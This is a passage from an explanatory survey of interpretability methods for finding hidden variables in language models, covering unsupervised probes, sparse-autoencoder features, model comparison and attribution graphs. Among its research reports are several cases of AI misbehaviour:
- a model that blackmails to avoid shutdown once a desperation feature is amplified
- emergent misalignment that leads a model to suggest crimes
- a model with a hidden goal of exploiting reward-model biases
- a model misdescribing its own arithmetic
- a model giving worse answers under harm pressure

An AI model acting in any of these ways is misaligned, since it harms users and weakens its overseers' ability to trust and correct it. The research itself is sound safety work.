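An anomaly score does not identify the variable. Burns and colleagues took another approach in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a named variable, truth, and tries to find it without labels. This would help in cases like the guarded vault, where people cannot label the examples that matter most, and would avoid assuming that the model agrees with its human labellers.

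CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes an activation from each. It standardises the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which removes most of the difference due to the final word. It then trains a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise the sum over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

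where x⁺ is the "Yes" activation and x⁻ the "No" activation. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Burns and colleagues hoped that few variables other than truth would have this consistency.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can have it. Let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If a probe gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text 1 − h, the loss for each question is

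[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

because h is always 0 or 1. The probe is perfect by the standard of CCS, though it ignores whether cats are mammals. A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. If we take any probe, choose any set of questions and replace p with 1 − p for both texts in each pair, the answers to those questions reverse. The loss stays the same, provided that its second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Every possible pattern of answers therefore has a probe that scores as well as the original.

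The theorems don't establish that a linear probe could express all these patterns, or that training would find them. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the paired answers, and added a distraction by ending each text with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. On activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. Many CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly predicted which word ended the text. Two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis and k-means (which divides the points into two clusters), predicted the word nearly as reliably.

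In a more realistic version, each text said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. All the methods learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice answered sample questions correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her likely wrong answers to new questions about companies, although she had not stated an opinion on them. The standard methods were less affected.

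A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answer. The unsupervised methods also succeeded in a sense, because they found a real variable that nobody had labelled, "Banana" or "Shed". Calling it truth would have been a mistake, and "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name too. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could simply have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text. They expect better consistency tests to face a similar problem, since a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own.

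### More recent work on salience

A variable is salient when it accounts for much of the variation among activations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the second term of the CCS loss pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. Instead of training one probe from a random start, they calculate a ranked list of perpendicular directions. The score of a direction v is

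−2 × Σ (v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

A pair of texts raises the score if its activations fall on opposite sides of the average along v and lowers it if they fall on the same side. Two or more high scores are a warning that the pairs differ in more than one way.

This happened with COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects on which CCS did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the strongest values along the top direction and saw that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. In one example, about a host who served dinner, the two options were that his guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Nobody had set out to find sentiment in COPA, so this is a small example of the kind of discovery these methods aim for.

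*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that standardising the "Yes" and "No" texts removes the most salient difference between them, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. It proposes clustering the activations first and standardising each cluster separately. According to Schouten and Bloem, this improves accuracy in various settings.

It has not solved the problem in general. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared a range of methods on maths problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods were unsupervised, and others were trained on easier labelled questions. Adding a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less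 than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, most methods followed the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

A variable can also be too weakly represented to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. Their unsupervised method did no better than chance at picking the poem that fit this preference, because nothing connected the sun with the model's idea of a good poem.

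Canavan and colleagues had some success by combining up to 256 directions instead of relying on the most salient one. On the political statements, only combinations of principal components tracked factual correctness more closely than political leaning. But these combinations did not work reliably on other datasets. The directions also had to be weighted, either by majority agreement, which can favour the same distracting feature again, or with labels from an easier task.

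## Choosing among millions of features

Engels and colleagues could look through about 2,000 clusters by eye, but the dictionaries for large chatbots have far too many entries for that. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4.

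More recent public dictionaries are smaller but cover more layers. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The widest have 1 million entries, although Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B with about 80,000 entries per layer, or roughly five million in total. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

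Researchers can ignore some features from the start. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which still had nearly 12 million live features. The team expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, so many of them are probably failures of training. But a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead too.

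### Writing and scoring descriptions

Nobody can write 12 million descriptions by hand, so researchers use automatic interpretation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked. The model described what the passages had in common. For a feature active on words such as "return" and "retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

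A language model then tests the description on other passages. In the older method, simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less computation. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it picks out the passages in which the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A third test uses a small embedding model to check whether the description is closer to activating passages than to others.

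To compare the tests, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text:

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs are for scoring with Llama 3.1 70B. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200. At the same prices, checking them by detection would cost about $5,900, or $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer.

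### How descriptions fail

The choice of passages affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the descriptions were precise but missed many weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes produced descriptions too vague to be useful. Descriptions were also likely to be poor for features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. Rare features may get no description at all. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens of text. Only 1% were never active in text closer to the SAE's training data, so a feature that seems dead may be active in different text.

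A wrong description can also score well. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so a description that covers only Socrates would look perfect. Paulo and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. But if half the activating passages were about Los Angeles, the incomplete description would still score 75%.

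Zhang and Wang instead give a language model three passages on which a feature has low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them using only the feature's description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. They tested more than 600 SAEs and divided the features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not show it. Still, someone who starts with the most dominant features will tend to get slightly worse descriptions.

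Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which can hide a variable from anyone reading descriptions. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the activations where neither feature was active, "aim" usually became more likely. The features' descriptions mention only the two grammatical contexts, not this shared effect.

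Some features are easier to describe by what they make a model write. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that led Gemma 2 9B to produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple pattern in the input explained it. For such features they proposed an intervention score:

S = average of log p(z | text written with the feature turned up) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

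Here z is the description, and p is the probability a language model assigns to it after reading the text. A high score means the description fits the feature's effect. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a researcher who discards every feature with a low fuzzing score may lose some that have a clear effect.

### An illustrative screening calculation

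Suppose a dictionary has 10 million features, of which 100 matter to an investigator. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the filter is better than many real ones are likely to be. It would flag

0.90 × 100 = 90 relevant features
0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 99,999 irrelevant features

Only 90 of the 100,089 flagged features, or about 0.09%, are relevant. At one minute each, reading all the flagged features would take nearly 1,700 hours. For half of the flagged features to be relevant, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in every 111,000 irrelevant features.

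A second filter with the same error rates would leave 81 relevant features among about 1,080, and a third would leave 73 among 83. These figures assume that the filters' errors are independent, but three filters that all rely on the same faulty description will tend to make the same errors.

The 90% figure is also optimistic for unanticipated variables. A filter might catch nearly every feature about lying but miss every feature for a variable that nobody associates with danger. Spot checks would be unlikely to reveal the loss, because the first filter rejects about 9.9 million features and only 10 of them matter. A random sample of 1,000 rejected features would have about a one in a thousand chance of including any of those 10.

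### Searching for words

The easiest way to filter features is to search their descriptions for terms such as "deception" or "bioweapon". Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, offers this search on its *gemma-3-27b* page. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, bias and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without telling lies.

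A word search can find only variables that the investigator thought to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a related filter. For each subject area, the researchers took the 200 features whose activation rose most after harmful training and the 200 whose activation fell most. They then chose among these by hand, prioritizing descriptions that mentioned jailbreaks, harmful or deceptive content, or sarcasm. Sarcasm is a surprising warning sign, and it was included because earlier researchers had found it by comparing models.

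### Comparing a model before and after training

That earlier work studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. For example, after training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

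To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and averaged each feature's increase in activation.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
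3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They interpreted these 10 using the texts that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect, which ranked tenth by increase, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the altered models. This is good evidence that the models use the feature. The claim that it represents a character is an interpretation, although some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

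Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, which the researchers had not set out to find. A word search would probably have missed two more, described as a "mixed-genre textual corpus" and "English first-person reflective prose and dialogue". The latter ranked 573rd, so a shorter list of candidates would have excluded it.

Steps 1 and 3 depended on knowing about the misalignment beforehand. In a fairer test of discovery, Wang and colleagues repeated step 1 using only the texts from the bad training, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features with the largest increases. That is at least 4 in 100, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in the screening example. Someone with no suspicion of misalignment could therefore have read all 100 descriptions and noticed them. Wang and colleagues did not know how to do the steering step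 without a known behaviour to measure.

The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because the training was brief and narrow and the bad behaviour was obvious. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, add that the features that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. They used attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution to an output, and found more features that could steer the behaviour. They expect comparisons to work less well after broader training.

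A comparison discards whatever the two models share. If GPT-4o had learned in pretraining to represent whether a conversation was a test, and later training had not changed this, the feature's average change would be zero. The average would also be zero if the feature's increases on some prompts cancelled its decreases on others. A variable that first appeared during the later training might have no feature in the SAE, because the SAE had learned from the earlier model. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary of features from both models.

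### Ranking by downstream connections

Even a short list can contain features that look alike but affect the model's output differently. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two active features seemed to represent green, since both responded to similar texts about green and promoted related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

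The researchers could tell the two features apart by which later features each one influenced. Their measure, TWERA, adjusts the strength of the connection between two features for how they are active together on real text. The feature that changed the answer connected to colour names in many languages, including a feature for saying "green". The other connected to features for hex codes, which describe colours as numbers on web pages. This suggested asking the model for the hex value of green. On that prompt, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

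They then tested whether this information helps with prediction. They made 10 groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. Their score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking averages 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promoted lowered the score to 0.446, and also adding downstream connections lowered it to 0.355. In a group of five, the full drop from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the correct feature from an average rank of 2.8 to 2.4. The improvement is modest and the test was small, but the first score is a reason to be cautious about ordinary descriptions, which rely on the same kind of texts.

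The researchers also looked at features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent this. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

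Ranking features by their effects discards those that are inactive on the chosen inputs. The hex feature would have come last in a ranking based on the question about grass, although it controlled the answer to another question. Connections can reveal such a feature, but TWERA gives less weight to connections between features that rarely occur together in ordinary text, so it could overlook one that matters only in an unusual situation.

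### Averaging over a turn

The number of feature activations to examine also grows with the length of the text. If 128 features are active at each token, a 500-token answer produces 64,000 activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes many of these features as "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, therefore average the activations over a whole turn in a conversation before training the SAE:

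x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_n) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the turn. The SAE learns to rebuild x̄, so each turn has about 128 active features, however long it is. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out, while the topic and tone remain.

Der and colleagues trained such an SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot. In one conversation, the chatbot said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, but the correct answer is 88. Features from an ordinary SAE indicated digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged feature was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". A person might not think to look for this variable, although the feature may reflect the kind of puzzle more than any recognition of the mistake. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast between the two kinds of SAE.

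In a larger test, a language model compared lists of feature descriptions with a summary of each turn. About 80% of the time, it judged the turn-averaged list more complete than a list of an ordinary SAE's features ranked by their highest activation. But the summary had 24 fields, chosen in advance, for things such as content and voice. The test therefore favors broad descriptions of known kinds, and a variable outside those fields doesn't count toward completeness.

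Averaging discards brief signals. If a variable has a strength of 10 at one token in a 500-token turn and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.02. The method could therefore miss a secret trigger word or a momentary suspicion that the user is lying. In another test, which measured how much detail the method loses, a language model had to pick the right turn out of ten using descriptions of that turn's features. It succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features but only 74% with the turn-averaged ones.

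### Agents that inspect features

A language model can also act as an agent, choosing its own experiments on a feature instead of reading a fixed set of examples. Paulo and colleagues mention an earlier agent that did this for neurons in vision models. Opus 4.7 had a more limited role in the test of similar features, because the researchers selected the candidates and the evidence.

Cost limits how many features an agent can examine. In the most expensive form of simulation scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 500,000 tokens per feature, which cost $2.19. At those prices, an agent that used as many tokens would cost about $22 million for 10 million features, $219,000 for the 100,000 flagged in the screening example, and $2,190 for a final thousand. Prices have fallen since, but researchers still have a reason to use agents last, on features that have passed the cheaper filters, although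 the agents then never see the features those filters rejected.

An agent can also discard a variable by choosing the wrong experiment. If it tested the hex feature only with questions about grass, leaves and limes, it would conclude the feature did nothing. An agent with access to the feature's downstream connections would have a reason to ask about hex codes.

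## Tracing backward from behaviour

With the methods described so far, researchers start with a set of features, clusters or directions and then work out what each one does. They can also start with something the model wrote, such as a wrong answer or the last word of a poem, and look for the internal variables that produced it. They do not have to name those variables in advance, and they can skip the millions of features that played no part in the output.

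### Estimating what a feature contributed

The most direct test is ablation, which means removing a feature, running the model again and checking how much less likely the output becomes. But ablation takes a separate run for each feature. *Week 7*, a set of university course notes from Bau Lab, explains the same problem for the tokens of a prompt. OpenAI's SAEs for this kind of work typically have 2 million features, so explaining one answer would take 2 million runs.

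Dupre la Tour and Mossing use attribution to estimate the result of every ablation at once. Let L be the loss on an answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. If a is the activation and d is a feature's direction, a · d measures how far the activation points along the feature. To "remove" the feature, they replace this number with its average over a wide range of text, ā · d. The loss then changes by

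ΔL = L(with ā · d) − L(with a · d)

Over a short distance the loss is close to a straight line, so the change is roughly the slope times the distance moved. The slope along the feature is g · d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

One backward pass through the model gives g, and computing each feature's attribution then takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on a prompt and 1 on average, and the slope g is −0.2. Its attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so removing it would multiply the answer's probability by about 0.67. If the baseline is zero instead of the average, the attribution is the activation times the gradient, with the sign reversed.

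A feature scores highly only if it could make the answer more likely and is unusually active on the prompt. Scoring by the gradient alone would also favour many features that could make the answer more likely but were inactive.

The estimate fails where the loss is strongly curved. For example, suppose an answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is 6 and comes entirely from one feature. The loss is almost flat at s = 6, so attribution predicts that removing the feature would raise it by only 0.015. The actual rise would be 0.69, as the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.5. Attribution can therefore miss the only cause of a high-probability answer. Integrated gradients, a refinement of the method, reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the baseline and the actual value.

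### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

Many of the features behind a harmful answer only supply its grammar or topic. To filter these out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared pairs of answers. They took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and found prompts to which it sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one. This gave them 35 pairs. For each pair, they subtracted a feature's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad one. They measured attribution over the tokens of the prompt, which both answers share, so only the gradients differ:

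difference = −((g_bad − g_good) · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A feature that helps both answers equally scores zero. The researchers averaged the differences over all the pairs, kept the 100 features with the highest scores and steered models with each one. Many of the top features had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

The researchers repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both studies, which they had not expected. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long-form political argument, and that description alone would probably have led to a political label. But it described the text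 that models wrote under steering as provocative and aggressive, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

This way of tracing backward, called latent attribution, needs only the misbehaving model, while the comparison of models that uncovered the "toxic persona" needs versions from before and after the bad training. Latent attribution can find a feature that both versions share, and it also found more features that could steer the behaviour. However, it needs examples of the bad behaviour even to list candidate features, whereas a comparison of models can rank features by their change in activation and needs a known behaviour only for the steering test that follows. Latent attribution would also miss a variable that arises only while the model is writing its answer, because it scores only the prompt.

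### Building an attribution graph

A ranked list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, map these steps as an attribution graph, which explains a single output token. They build it as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation, but a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The result is a "replacement model".
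2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream too.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw an edge from each active feature, prompt token and error node to the features and outputs that it affects. The size of an edge is the source's strength times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
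5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Freezing makes the fourth step exact, because the connections between features are then linear. The fifth step has to count indirect influence as well. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

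B = A + A² + A³ + ...

Suppose an output gets 20% of its input directly from a "Texas" feature and 50% from a "say Austin" feature, which gets 60% of its input from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" on the output is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

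The exact match in the third step doesn't show that the graph is right, because the error nodes guarantee it. The replacement model could produce the same output as the original through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppress features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

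That is good support for the graphs, but the individual checks are less strict than they seem. With attention frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, so only effects two or more steps away really test the graph. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to make features negative because setting them to zero had too little effect.

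### Intermediates that appeared in the graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", though the prompt never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it had used the intermediate step. The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

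The result for poetry was harder to predict than the involvement of Texas. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a different line ending in "habit", and steering at any other token had no effect. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

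A probe could probably have found the planned word too, but only if someone had suspected a plan and thought to look at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis also present in the graph.

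Lindsey and colleagues found an unexpected variable while studying how Haiku does arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Haiku approximates the answer and separately works out its last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When asked how it got 95, though, it described carrying the 1. The same feature was active on citations of academic journals, including one to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Few people would have thought to train a probe for this variable, the last digit of the year before a journal's first volume.

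Another graph came from a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing it and related features reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the model's hidden goal of exploiting these biases, but they were surprised that the feature was active in every conversation.

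The researchers believe they would not have guessed many of their results in advance. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, because they didn't record their expectations beforehand.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a case that an ordinary attribution graph could not have explained, because the important step took place in attention. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer for harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They call this effect harm pressure.

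A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the model could still identify the right answer. The attention heads that normally fetch the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option, which rules out a late layer reversing a correct choice.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and draws more on the positions that match better. Both the query and the key are sums over features, so the match score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer pairs with the "correct answer" key and raises the score. Under harm pressure, a "refuse-and-redirect" query feature also paired with keys that detect harmful phrases, which lowered the score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000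 random pairs.

Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, which is strong evidence that the model uses the feature. The accuracy of 48.1%, which is close to guessing, suggests interference with the search for the right answer rather than a strategy of choosing the wrong one, which would push accuracy towards zero.

Parts of the mechanism remain unclear. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy, although amplifying it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Parts of the activation missing from the researchers' dictionary also interacted with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out. The base model, Haiku before its training as an assistant, showed no effect of harm pressure.

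### When an intervention creates its own pathway

All these studies rely on interventions to show that the model uses a variable. One such intervention is activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another, as Nanda did with single neurons in Othello-GPT. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can give misleading evidence when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component.

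Their example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, it has three internal values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

In normal use, only the third value affects the output, because the network ignores the first and the second is always zero. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the internal values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch does this by using the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, which never happens in a normal run, so it only seems to have found where the network stores its input. Copying the first and second values in full from the x = 5 run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

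Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone. The correct answer is Mary. They searched an MLP layer and found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers and think patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. They also think the effect explains why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not appear to store it.

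In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. One test for the illusion removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right one. Patching it gives 5, but only 1.8 after the removal, so the test rejects a correct answer. They argue that real representations often extend into directions that the next layer ignores, and that this is a fact about their geometry.

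They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patches changed the model's answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a more sensitive measure, the change in the gap between the two names' scores.

The reply weakens the test and the claim that the problem is common, but the toy network still shows that a successful patch does not prove that the network ordinarily uses the patched direction. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most. Transcoder features are probably safer because they come from the model's normal activity, but researchers often steer them well beyond their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply features at six times their usual strength to make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms.

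### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. Even there, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. (The test used tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

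In one example graph, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, because a single error node breaks a chain. The graphs for some prompts are much less complete. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

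Frozen attention hides other explanations. When asked to choose from three dates for the end of the Second World War, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature on option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as in the harm-pressure study, can help, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of active features. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, about 235 features are active at each token, so any two tokens can have up to about 55,000 pairs.

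The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behaviour. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. A graph for the Jordan question alone would have omitted the suppressed features.

Long answers are also hard to study this way, because each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph. At one hour each, the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would take about six months of full-time work. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, note that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and propose studying whole sentences instead of single tokens.

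Other researchers can now test the method, because Anthropic released tools in May 2025 for building graphs of open models. According to a later review on Neuronpedia, existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about safety audits, where they think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss a dangerous computation.

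### Behaviour that nobody has noticed

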